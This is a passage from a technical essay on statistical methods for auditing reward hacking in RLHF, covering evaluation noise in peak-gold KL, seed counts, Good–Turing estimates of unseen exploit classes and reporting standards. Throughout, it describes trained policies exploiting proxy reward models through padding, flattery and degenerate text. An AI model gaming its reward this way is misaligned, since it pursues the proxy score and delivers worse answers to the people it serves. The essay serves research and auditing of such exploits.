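Errors of that size are realistic. Wolf and colleagues scored their policies on 2,000 held-out instructions at each evaluation. If the gold scores of single answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the average over 2,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.022. If training raises the average gold score by about 1, that error is about 2% of the peak height.

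Suppose that many runs share exactly the curve in the table. A researcher evaluates each run at checkpoints spaced 0.1d* apart, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 2% of the peak height. (Without a KL penalty, evaluating at regular intervals gives roughly this spacing.) The highest-scoring checkpoint is the true peak in only about 34% of runs, and the estimated peak-gold KL has a standard deviation of about 12 nats, all of it from evaluation noise. The total standard deviation between runs in the invented crossed design earlier was 9.8 nats, so a team with this much evaluation noise could report a similar spread even if its runs did not differ.

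### Separating noise from real differences

Evaluating on more prompts narrows the range of plausible peaks only slowly. Near the peak, the loss of gold score grows with the square of the distance from d*, so halving the measurement error narrows the range only by a factor of about 1.4. In the example, using four times as many prompts shrinks the range from 36–79 nats to 41–72 nats. Halving its width would take about 16 times the original number.

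For each seed and configuration, Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU to run all four rounds of their pipeline, and another 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Scoring four times as many prompts would take about 72 hours, twice as long as running the pipeline.

Fitting a curve through all the checkpoints estimates the peak much more precisely than picking the highest one. If a run in the example continues to 2d*, or 218 nats, and the researcher fits α and β to its 20 checkpoints, the standard deviation of the estimated peak falls from 12 nats to about 1. If the run stops just past the peak, at 66 nats, the standard deviation is about 4 nats. The falling part of the curve helps because a steep slope determines the parameters more precisely than a flat top does.

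These figures assume that the formula describes the runs exactly. If it doesn't, the fit will misplace the peak, but probably in much the same way for every run of one recipe, so comparisons between runs will be less affected than the estimated location. The researcher should leave out the earliest checkpoints, where Gao and colleagues doubt the formula, and check whether the remaining points scatter evenly around the fitted curve.

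The KL at which the gold score falls to a set fraction of its peak, on the steep part of the curve, is more stable than the KL of the peak itself. In the example, the score falls to 80% of its peak at about 157 nats, and a measurement error there of 2% of the peak height moves the crossing point by only about 7 nats. The formula also puts the return to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak. If the curves from the first round of training by Wolf and colleagues followed the formula, their zero crossing at roughly 200 nats would put the peak near 27 nats.

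Choosing the highest checkpoint also overestimates its score, because a checkpoint is more likely to score highest when its error is positive. In the example, the chosen checkpoint's measured score exceeds its true score by about 2% of the peak height on average. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the peak using half of the evaluation prompts and score that checkpoint on the other half. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the prompts.

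A study can also measure the noise without extra training if it saves the gold score of every answer at every checkpoint. The researcher resamples the prompts many times, finds the peak again each time, and calculates the standard deviation of its KL. Suppose the peaks of a set of runs have a standard deviation of 16 nats and resampling within a run gives 12. The real variance between runs is then about 256 − 144 = 112, for a standard deviation of about 10.6 nats. If resampling gives about the same standard deviation as the set of runs, the study has no evidence that its runs peak at different KLs.

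All the runs should use the same evaluation prompts. Some prompts get higher gold scores than others whatever the policy does, and with fixed prompts this affects every checkpoint equally. The remaining noise comes mostly from sampling the answers.

Precision matters less when the aim is a safe stopping point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes running PPO several times without a KL penalty, using a gold model to find where overoptimisation begins in each run, and keeping the most conservative point. The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, and it gets lower as runs are added. In the example, where all the runs truly peak at 55 nats, the lowest of five estimates averages about 43. But the curve is so flat that stopping there loses only about 1% of the gold score, which is worth accepting for protection against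 a run that really does peak early.

### Averaging curves and averaging peaks

Studies often average the gold curves of several runs and read off the peak of the average. That peak generally differs from the average of the individual peaks, as it does for two runs with the same β but α/β ratios of 2.6 and 3.4.

| Curve | Peak-gold KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | 24.5 |
| Run 2 | 121.5 |
| Average of the two peaks | 73 |
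| Peak of the averaged curve | 54.6 |

Averaging two curves with the same β gives a curve of the same form with the average α. Its gold score peaks at the geometric mean of the two runs' peak KLs, which is never larger than their ordinary average. The averaged curve's peak KL can fall further below the average of the runs' peak KLs if the runs differ in β. For example, with α = 3 and β equal to 0.8 and 1.2, the runs peak at about 245 and 20 nats, which average to 132 nats, but the averaged curve peaks at 55 nats.

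Neither number is typical of the runs here. In run 1, a policy stopped at 55 nats would already have lost about 10% of its best gold score. In run 2, it would still be about 6% short of its best.

Runs that end at different KL values distort the average further. Suppose that five runs have a steady gold score of 1.0 and end at 120 nats, while three others have a steady score of 0.4 and continue to 200 nats. The average is 0.775 up to 120 nats, then drops to 0.4 because only the three weaker runs remain, even though no run got worse.

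Wolf and colleagues grouped the checkpoints from all their seeds into ranges of KL and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the gold score in each range. Such a plot can have the same problem, and it can also have few points at large KL, where checkpoints are further apart. If a run has 20 evaluations evenly spaced in training and ends at 400 nats, it has about a one in three chance of having a checkpoint between 195 and 205 nats, so eight runs would give about three points in that range. Wolf and colleagues also plotted each seed's curve separately, so a reader can check whether the average hides a split between runs.

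### What the published runs show

Gao and colleagues don't say in their text or captions how many seeds they used for their reinforcement learning runs, and they describe no error bars. They mention averaging over several seeds only for a plot of best-of-1,000 scores. They report that the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, and they saw similar results with a second, much larger proxy. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the peak moved a great deal between seeds, so this is some evidence that the spread in their setting was modest, but it rests on two comparisons.

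Later studies repeated their runs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues with open models, and tested whether combining several proxies makes them harder to exploit. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an OpenAI study that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. (This is a different team from the one whose policy learned to answer "{".)

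| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Seeds | What changes with the seed | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Three in one PPO figure, one in the others | PPO | Mean and standard deviation of the gold score along the KL axis |
| Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues | 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion | Four at each size | Fine-tuning, reward model and PPO | Win rate of the final checkpoint |
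| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | Eight, or four in one configuration | Apparently the whole pipeline | Mean and standard deviation of the gold score by KL range, and a curve for each seed |

None of these studies reports a standard deviation for the peak-gold KL, and neither does more recent work. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) measures the KL at each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts and combines three seeds, but it summarises the KL as an average over time, which describes how far a policy drifted overall rather than the KL at which its answers were best.

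Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues report the largest differences between seeds. Two of their runs with the smallest policy reached a KL of about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these runs to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to write whole sentences with no spaces between the words. These two runs had higher rewards than the other seeds even after the KL penalty, so choosing the best seed by training reward would have selected one of them.

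The four proxy reward models of this size had nearly the same validation accuracy (mean 62.8%, standard deviation 0.2 points), so it was little help in predicting that the seeds would diverge. The proxies were also weak, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs. The study scored only the final checkpoints, so it does not show where each run's gold score peaked, or whether the working runs would have failed in the same way with more training.

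Wolf and colleagues also found that some seeds overoptimised strongly while others did not. Each round of their iterated set-up collects new preferences, trains a new reward model and then trains the policy again. When each round continued from the last policy, a badly overoptimised seed did not recover. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies improved the average across seeds, but the worst ones still did not recover. With either starting point, an early difference between seeds can therefore persist for the rest of the experiment. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust choice.

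### Is the variation between seeds really low?

Coste and colleagues used a single PPO seed in most of their figures "due to the low variance observed". They observed it in the gold scores of three seeds per method in their main PPO figure, where each method used the KL penalty that gave the best final performance. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so these settings tended to keep the runs away from the collapse. Several of the single-seed figures include runs with no penalty, which do overoptimise. The gold score could easily vary more between seeds in those runs, and three runs of each method at its best penalty can't rule that out.

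Three runs also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normal, the true value could be up to about six times the observed one.

Coste and colleagues also cut their PPO plots at a KL of 150. They say that most runs do not go that far, but those that do are probably the ones that drifted most, and the cut removes the part of the curve where their gold scores might have fallen. The 150 is also not comparable with KL values in other studies, because Coste and colleagues average half the square of the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. They do this because the usual estimate, the average log-ratio, is noisy and can be negative. The two measures agree only when the policies are close. If the calculation uses whole answers, a value of 150 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of about 17, and the ordinary KL could then be at most about 17 nats. Squaring also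 exaggerates differences between runs, since a log-ratio that is 10% larger gives a value that is 21% larger.

If runs differ only in α, a difference of 5% of the peak height between their gold scores at d* corresponds to a difference of about 10% in their peak-gold KL. A narrow band around the averaged curve therefore limits how far apart the true peaks can be, but only to about twice the width of the band in percentage terms. Plotting against KL also hides differences in speed. Two policies can follow the same gold curve while one takes twice as many steps to reach the peak, and a researcher who stops training after a fixed number of steps would get very different results from them.

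The claim may be compatible with the failed seeds in the other two studies. Coste and colleagues repeated only the PPO stage in that figure, whereas Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues also retrained the initial policy and the reward model. Perhaps PPO adds little variation when the reward model is frozen, and most of the spread in the summarisation runs came from the earlier stages. No study here measures these two sources of variation in the gold peak separately.

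Experiments with other rewards suggest that reinforcement learning alone can add a lot of variation between runs. In the code-test runs by Deng and colleagues, onset varied widely even among runs with the same recipe and prompt order. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with three seeds for each of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly each policy's behaviour depended on its reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign varied with the seed. With the faithfulness reward, it ranged from +0.063 to +0.110. A study with one seed for each reward could have found a large advantage for faithfulness or a small one for accuracy. Neither experiment used a preference reward model, so they don't show that Coste and colleagues were wrong about their own runs, but they make it risky to assume low variance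 without measuring it.

Even low variance in the gold score would not be enough for an auditor, because the score does not show which exploit a policy uses. Two runs could have identical gold curves even if one loses a fifth of its gold score to padding and the other loses the same amount to flattery.

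## How many runs are enough

The number of runs a study needs depends on its question. One run can prove that a recipe sometimes leads to an exploit. It takes 11 runs to be fairly sure of finding an exploit that appears in a quarter of runs, and comparing two recipes can easily take more than 30.

The calculations below treat runs as independent samples from one training recipe, so each run must resample every source of randomness. If ten runs share one prompt order, the results apply only to that order.

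### Finding an exploit at least once

Suppose an exploit has discovery probability p. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that down to 5%, a study needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Discovery probability | Runs to see it once (95% confidence) | Runs to see it twice (95% confidence) | Chance that three runs all miss it |
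|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 11 | 18 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 86% |

A second sighting protects against a labelling mistake, but it takes about 60% more runs.

Nobody knows p in advance, so the auditor has to choose the smallest value worth catching. If a company will train one production policy with the same recipe, an exploit with p = 0.05 has a 5% chance of appearing in it. Whether that risk justifies 59 runs depends on how much harm the exploit would do. A small pilot study doesn't help much with the choice, because if an exploit appears in one of three runs, the 95% interval for p runs from about 1% to 91%.

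Finding every exploit takes more runs than finding a particular one. Suppose a reward model has five exploits, and each run finds each exploit independently with probability p = 0.25. Eleven runs find all five only 81% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 16 runs.

An auditor who only wants to find exploits, not measure how often one recipe produces them, should vary the recipe too. Suppose an exploit appears in half of the runs under one prompt schedule and never under another. An auditor who picks one schedule at random and does all ten runs under it will miss the exploit about half the time. One who does five runs under each schedule will miss it only about 3% of the time. But the ten runs then don't estimate any single recipe's discovery probability very well.

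### When no run shows the exploit

The same formula, solved for p, shows how much a set of clean runs can rule out. If n runs never show an exploit, the 95% upper bound on its discovery probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an exploit appears in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would produce it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 10% for thirty. For ten or more runs, 3/n is a good approximation. A study that trains three policies, finds no exploitation and concludes that the reward model is robust has therefore ruled out, at 95% confidence, only exploits that appear in more than 63% of runs.

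Here n counts training runs, not sampled answers. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) computes the same kind of bound for language model agents choosing tools. It pools 1,000 trials, 200 from each of five seeds, which is valid because the trials are independent, whereas answers from one trained policy all depend on the same training run. Sampling 1,000 clean answers from each of three policies shows that those three rarely use the exploit, but the bound on the chance that a fourth policy learns it is still 63%.

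The bound also applies only to runs of the same length. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) studied fuzzing, which means feeding a program random inputs to try to make it crash. They ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, 30 times on an image-processing program. The median run had found no crashes after 13 hours but 39 crashes after 24. If all 30 runs had stopped at 12 hours, the program could have looked much safer than it was.

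### Estimating what is still unseen

Auditors also want to know whether there are exploits that no run has found yet. They can judge this from how many runs found each exploit, but not from the number of runs alone. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to the same problem in fuzzing. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but the number of species caught only once helps estimate how many are missing. Common species provide almost no information about this, since any reasonable sample would include them.

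Suppose that ten runs of one recipe against a frozen reward model end with these dominant exploits: padding in five runs, flattery in three, and two other classes in one run each. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next run will show a new class:

chance of a new class ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. Here it is 2 / 10 = 20%. To see why this works, set aside each run in turn and ask whether its exploit appears in the other nine. It doesn't for two of the ten runs, so in this sample a run shows something new, compared with the other nine, 20% of the time.

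The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of classes. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of classes that no run has found is the sum of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Similar sums give the expected number of classes seen once (f₁) and seen twice (f₂). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality relates the three sums and gives a lower bound:

unseen classes ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The two sides are equal on average when all the classes are equally likely. Here no class appears exactly twice, so the formula would divide by zero, and a corrected version replaces f₁² / (2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2. This gives an estimate of 0.9 unseen classes, or about five classes in all.

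An extension of these formulas predicts what more runs would find. With f₀ as the estimated number of unseen classes and S as the number already found, the expected total after m more runs is

S + f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))^m]

In this example, ten more runs would raise the expected total from 4 to about 4.8. Böhme repeats ecologists' rule of thumb that a study should not extrapolate beyond twice its current size.

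Ten runs are very few for any of these estimates. The table shows how the estimates change when one run turns out differently. It includes the earlier example in which a team sorted the same ten runs once by a narrow rule and once by a broad one.

| Study | Runs per class | Chance of a new class | Estimated total classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study as described | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 20% | 4.9 |
| One rare exploit replaced by padding | 6, 3, 1 | 10% | 3.0 |
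| One padding run replaced by a new exploit | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 7.7 |
| Earlier example, narrow rule | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 8.0 |
| Earlier example, broad rule | 7, 3 | 0% | 2.0 |

A change in one run moves the estimated total from 4.9 to 3.0 or 7.7. Böhme cites a proof that the Good–Turing estimator's mean squared error is below 1/n, which for ten runs guarantees a typical error under 32 percentage points. Lowering this bound to 10 points would take 100 runs. Böhme tested the method on months of fuzzing on six programs, which produced vastly more samples than any set of training runs will.

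The labelling rule matters just as much. Under the broad rule, the chance of a new class is zero only because rare exploits have been merged into common ones. Splitting one exploit into several near-duplicates raises that chance by creating classes that appear once. Fuzzing researchers have seen both errors. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashes that AFL had marked as unique, then applied the program's later bug fixes to see which ones disappeared. Nine fixes removed all of them. Another common method of grouping crashes also overcounted, and in five cases it hid a bug by grouping the only crash that bug had caused with a different bug.

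Both estimators assume that each class keeps the same probability from one sample to the next. Repeated training runs satisfy this better than fuzzing does, because AFL reuses inputs that worked, which changes the probabilities as it runs. After ten minutes of fuzzing one program, the extrapolation formula predicted that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the code by minute 15, but it covered 83.3%. The probabilities also change as a policy trains, but each new run starts from the same initial policy. The assumption fails if the team changes the prompts or repairs the reward model partway through the series of runs.

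The estimates also cover only the exploits that the recipe can reach. An exploit that the policy never writes, before or during training, doesn't add to f₁. Klees and colleagues found that the starting point can matter more than the choice of fuzzer. When they started from an empty file, the fuzzer AFL found a median of 448 crashes in one program and the fuzzer AFLFast found 1,239. When they started from a small valid file, the medians were 23 and 24. More runs from one initial policy therefore can't replace runs from a different one.

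If a study records every exploit class found in each run, not just the dominant one, f₁ / n estimates the expected number of new classes in the next run, where f₁ is the number of classes found in exactly one run and n is the number of runs. Runs without an exploit are included in n, but "none" is not counted as a class.

The Good–Turing estimate also covers a particular serious exploit that no run has shown. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of finding an error that hasn't appeared yet is at most the chance of finding anything new. In the ten-run study, this suggests at most a 20% chance that the next run will show a serious new exploit. The 26% bound from ten clean runs is safer to rely on because it comes with 95% confidence, while the 20% is only an estimate.

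### The typical onset or peak

A study that measures a quantity such as the onset step or the peak-gold KL can put an interval around the median without assuming a shape for the distribution. Each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so all n runs fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 6.25% for five runs and 3.1% for six. The range from the lowest to the highest of six runs therefore contains the median about 97% of the time, and six is the smallest number of runs for which this coverage reaches 95%.

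With more runs, the study can drop the extremes. The last two columns of the table show the typical interval width for onset and for peak-gold KL, assuming roughly normal distributions. The onset column uses the standard deviation of about 40% estimated earlier for code-test runs, and the KL column uses the 9.8 nats from the invented crossed design.

| Runs | Interval | Confidence | Typical width for onset | Typical width for peak-gold KL |
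|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Lowest to highest | 96.9% | 101% of the typical onset | 25 nats |
| 9 | Second lowest to second highest | 96.1% | 75% | 18 nats |
| 12 | Third lowest to third highest | 96.1% | 63% | 16 nats |
| 20 | Sixth lowest to sixth highest | 95.9% | 47% | 12 nats |

Six runs give a valid but very wide interval. If the typical onset is step 100, the interval might run from step 50 to step 150. The method also works with censored runs. If any of the six runs never reached onset, the upper end of the interval is "after the last step".

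Many studies use the bootstrap instead, which draws repeated samples from the observed runs to estimate how much their average varies. The bootstrap is unreliable with few runs because a handful of values can't represent the full distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends bootstrap intervals but found them too narrow with three runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

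A team that wants a safe stopping point cares more about early onsets than typical ones. If it stops training at the earliest onset seen in n runs, a new run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of starting to exploit the reward model before that point, which is 14% after six runs. The team needs 14 runs to be 95% confident that at most a fifth of future runs will start exploiting before the earliest observed onset. The calculation is the same as for finding an exploit, with p = 0.2.

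### Comparing two recipes

Suppose a team tests whether a change to the recipe prevents exploitation, and every run with the old recipe ends in exploitation while no run with the new one does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would divide the runs this completely if the change had no effect. With n runs of each recipe, that probability is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n, which is 2/20 = 10% for three runs each and 2/70 = 2.9% for four. Three runs of each recipe therefore can't reach the usual 5% level, and four can reach it only if the separation is complete.

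Complete separation is unlikely even when the effect is large. If the true rates are 90% and 10%, four runs of each recipe separate completely only 43% of the time. If the rates are 80% and 30%, ten runs of each recipe show a significant difference at the 5% level only 43% of the time. Roughly 20 runs of each are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

For a numerical outcome, a common approximation for the number of runs of each recipe is

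n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the study wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, and it is slightly optimistic when n is small. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each recipe, a gain of 3 points takes about 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 100.

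Even within one study, some outcomes vary much more from run to run than others. *QLPO* (2026) tested a method for shortening a model's reasoning, with three training seeds for each setting. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 68.7% with GRPO and 69.0% with the new method, with standard deviations of about half a point. By the formula, detecting that difference would take about 36 runs of each method. Average response length fell from 9,256 tokens with GRPO to 6,753 with the new method, which about three runs of each are enough to detect, even though length varied much more between seeds. For GRPO, the standard deviation was 12% of the average for length and less than 1% for accuracy. This suggests that an auditor shouldn't judge how much padding will vary by how stable benchmark scores are.

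### What deep RL found about seed counts

Researchers who train agents on video games and simulated robots have studied this problem for longer. Colas and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run using two identical algorithms, with five seeds for each, and a standard test found a significant difference between them (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had earlier split ten runs of one configuration into two groups of five and reported p = 0.0016. That p-value is probably too low, since the test used whole learning curves, whose points are not independent.

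Small samples also miss real differences. In another comparison by Colas and colleagues, five runs of each algorithm had a 51% chance of missing an apparent difference of about 1,400 points in score, and ten runs had a 19% chance. They warn that a small pilot study tends to underestimate the standard deviation. In their example, an estimate from five pilot runs could easily be 40% too low, and the formula would then call for 7 runs when the study needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which for language models would often cost more than the study itself.

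Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, where published comparisons mostly used three or five runs. They found that a reliable median score across games takes 50 to 100 runs, though many researchers considered 20 or 30 enough. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. They recommend reporting intervals instead of significance tests, because a test reduces the result to a yes or no. Klees and colleagues recommend both. For an auditor, the interval is usually more useful because it shows how large an effect the runs have not ruled out.

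These numbers do not transfer directly to language models. The Atari agents started from scratch and learned from two to three hours of play, while a language model starts reinforcement learning with most of its abilities already in place. As a result, its average benchmark accuracy is often stable. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% across six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on a single benchmark can vary much more. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 7.7 points across three GRPO runs, depending on the measure. Three runs may be enough to compare average accuracy, but exploits are often rare and all-or-nothing, so studying them probably takes a number of runs closer to the Atari figures.

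Fuzzing researchers settled on a higher number of runs, but few of them do that many. Klees and colleagues (2018) did 30 runs of 24 hours each for most configurations. Of the 32 papers they reviewed, 17 didn't mention how many runs they did, which probably means one. Comparing single runs could reverse a result. On one program, an AFL run found about 1,200 crashes and an AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the studies it reviewed used 30 runs, and *SoK* (2024) still recommends doing enough runs and using a statistical test.

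### Sharing prompt orders to save runs

A comparison needs fewer runs if both recipes use the same set of prompt orders. In the invented crossed design, prompt order accounted for 64 of the 96 units of variance in peak-gold KL. If a given order shifts both recipes by the same amount, that part of the variance cancels when the researcher compares runs that share an order. By the formula, detecting a difference of 10 nats then takes about 5 runs of each recipe instead of about 15. The study still needs several orders, since one order could favour one of the recipes.

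*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which trained a new method and GRPO with the same three seeds, gives a hint of this effect. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of about 0.2. The two methods' own standard deviations were 0.60 and 0.46 points, so the differences would have had a standard deviation of about 0.8 if the runs were unrelated. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern less strongly. Three pairs could agree this closely by chance, but matching the prompt orders takes no extra compute and would save many runs if the effect is real.

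### What the runs cost

Deng and colleagues report how much compute their code-test runs used, so we can estimate how much these designs would need. One run with the 4-billion-parameter policy took about 49 GPU-hours on A100 chips, or about 12 hours on a machine with four of them. Ten runs with the 0.6-billion-parameter policy took about 133 GPU-hours.

| Question | Runs | GPU-hours (4B) | GPU-hours (0.6B) |
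|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exploit with p = 0.5 | 5 | 245 | 67 |
| Find an exploit with p = 0.25 | 11 | 539 | 146 |
| Find an exploit with p = 0.1 | 29 | 1,421 | 386 |
| Put a 95% interval around a median | 6 | 294 | 80 |
| Compare two recipes that separate completely | 8 | 392 | 106 |
| Compare two recipes that differ by one standard deviation | 32 | 1,568 | 426 |

An audit of a preference reward model would probably take more compute. Deng and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and code tests need no GPU, whereas a preference reward model needs one to score every answer. Gold scoring also takes compute. For Wolf and colleagues, it added about half as much as training used. Compute also depends on run length. The ten 4B runs in the environment with visible example tests each took about 74 GPU-hours for 400 steps.

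Researchers can use Good–Turing to estimate how much compute they need to find another class of exploit. If each run has a 20% chance of finding one, it should take about five runs on average, or 245 GPU-hours. At 5%, it would take about 20 runs, or 980 GPU-hours.

### Cheaper substitutes

The simplest way to save is to train smaller policies, since nearly four 0.6B runs fit in the budget of one 4B run. But a small policy can't find an exploit that needs skills it lacks. It may also exploit the reward where a larger policy would solve the problem, as Wu and Tang's 3B policy did on easier problems. A study should therefore check any exploit found with a small policy on the larger one, and finding no exploits in the small runs is only weak evidence that the larger policy won't find any.

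Simulation saves the most compute when a team has many recipes to compare. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten small runs, which together took less compute than three 4B runs, and could then simulate any number of recipes on ordinary processors. The simulator also requires data on how the initial policy behaves on each prompt, which adds to the total compute. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems produces about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 ordinary 4B runs sample during training. However, this sampling is needed only once for each initial policy, and sampling without training takes less compute.

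The simulator can help a team decide how long its real runs should be. But it puts all hacks in a single category and can't find an exploit that nobody has labelled, so simulated runs don't count towards any of the numbers of runs needed to discover exploits.

Measuring exposure before training requires only sampled answers and judge verdicts. It can reveal flaws that might take many training runs to find, but only among exploits that someone has already thought of.

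These methods work best together. With 1,000 GPU-hours, a team could do 20 runs of the 4B policy, which would give it a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 14% of runs. Or it could do ten 4B runs and 38 runs of the 0.6B policy. The ten 4B runs would reliably find only exploits that appear in more than 26% of 4B runs, but the 0.6B runs would reliably find any that appear in at least 8% of 0.6B runs. The mixed plan is better if the two policies tend to find the same exploits, and an exposure check on the exploits from the 0.6B runs would give some indication of this.

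### When to stop

The safest rule is to choose the number of runs before starting and to do them all. A team that decides along the way may stop when it likes the result. Suppose a team hoping for a clean audit does three runs and, if any of them shows an exploit, adjusts a hyperparameter and does three more. If the adjustments have no effect and the exploit appears in half of all runs, the team still has a 49% chance of getting a clean set of three within five attempts. A report that mentions only that set would be falsely reassuring.

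The same thing happens when a team compares recipes and tests for a difference every few runs. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, gives a false positive about 14% of the time. A team can plan for early looks by dividing the 5% between the tests. With two planned looks at 2.5% each, Fisher's test needs five runs of each recipe at the first look, even with complete separation. A study that compares ten exploit classes at once has the same problem, and dividing the 5% among them raises the minimum to six runs of each recipe.

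Stopping at the first run that shows an exploit is fine if the only question is whether the exploit can occur, but it biases the estimate of how often it occurs. If a team stops at run k, the first to show the exploit, and reports the discovery probability as 1/k, the estimate for an exploit with a true probability of 0.25 will average 0.46. If the team instead continues until a second run shows the exploit, at run m, the estimate 1/(m − 1) is unbiased.

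Three runs in a row with nothing new is too weak a reason to stop an open-ended search, because an undiscovered exploit with p = 0.1 will fail to appear in three runs 73% of the time. A better rule sets a minimum number of runs, then continues until the estimated cost of finding the next new class exceeds what the team is willing to pay. Under this rule, the team stops when the Good–Turing estimate of how often new classes appear happens to be low, so the estimate at that point will be too low on average. A fixed number of further runs after stopping gives a fairer check.

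Clean runs against the old reward model don't count towards the bound for the repaired one, because repairing the model changes the recipe. A new exploit can appear quickly, as one did in the two runs where Lyu and colleagues had blocked the original.

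## Reporting the spread

Readers can apply the calculations in the last section to someone else's study only if they know what every run found. Most papers give an average and an error bar, which suit a benchmark score but can't describe ten runs that ended on four different exploits.

Existing standards cover part of what is missing. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks authors for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and for a measure of variation with each average. The 2024 checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks authors to state which sources of variability their error bars capture and whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error (quoted in Recht, 2025, *standard error of what now*). However, the NeurIPS (2022) guidelines let authors omit error bars if they give a reason, such as the cost of computing.

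Studies of reward hacking from 2026 differ widely in how often they repeat a run. Of those described earlier, Wong and colleagues ran every experiment ten times, Lyu and colleagues used three seeds for each judge, and Heath ran most settings once. These papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

### What a reader needs

An exploit-discovery study should report:

- How many runs the team started, finished and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion.
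- What changed from run to run, and whether any runs shared a starting checkpoint or a prompt order.
- The rule for exploit classes and the threshold for onset, and whether the team chose them before seeing the results.
- A table with one row per run, giving the first exploit, the final exploit, the onset, the peak-gold KL and the gold score at the peak.
- A plot of the gold score against KL in which every run has its own line.

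A study should give its reason for excluding each run, because a crash can be evidence of an exploit. Excluding a run that stopped because a machine failed does no harm. But if a run stopped because its KL surged and its answers collapsed, the policy may have found an exploit, and excluding the run would hide it.

The number of runs can also overstate the evidence when the runs share a starting policy, as Lyu and colleagues' runs do. They computed their intervals by resampling whole runs. Resampling the 462 combinations of run and pattern would have treated the 14 patterns competing within each run as independent evidence.

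*Wrong the Same Way*, by Li and colleagues, is a good example of disclosure. Its policy has about 100,000 parameters and trains on an ordinary processor, so running ten seeds took little compute. The plots show individual seeds as dots or thin lines, and a table gives the number of seeds in each experiment (ten in most, five in one and three in another). One condition got more than ten seeds when the researchers tried to add seeds to every condition. They disclose this and explain that their plotting code uses only ten seeds per condition, whatever the results. Without such a rule, a team with 15 runs could choose the ten it liked best.

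The paper also shows how much the spread depends on the learning rate. Its selection rule picked the smallest learning rate whose training reward came within 0.001 of the best. At that rate, hacking with the wrong answer that was accepted on every problem rose in five of the ten seeds. At the next rate up, it rose in all ten, by an average of 60 percentage points. The paper reports results for every learning rate, so readers can see that the mixed result occurred at only one.

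Plotting each run as a separate line matters because an average curve may not resemble any of them. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On some tasks the runs split into successes and failures, and the average curve fell between the two groups and matched no run. They recommend drawing every run faintly and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With ten runs, an auditor can highlight the lowest, a middle one and the highest. Colouring the lines by final exploit would also show whether different exploits make the gold score fall at different distances.

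### A model report

The following report is invented. It describes the ten-run study from the last section in words that its team might have used.

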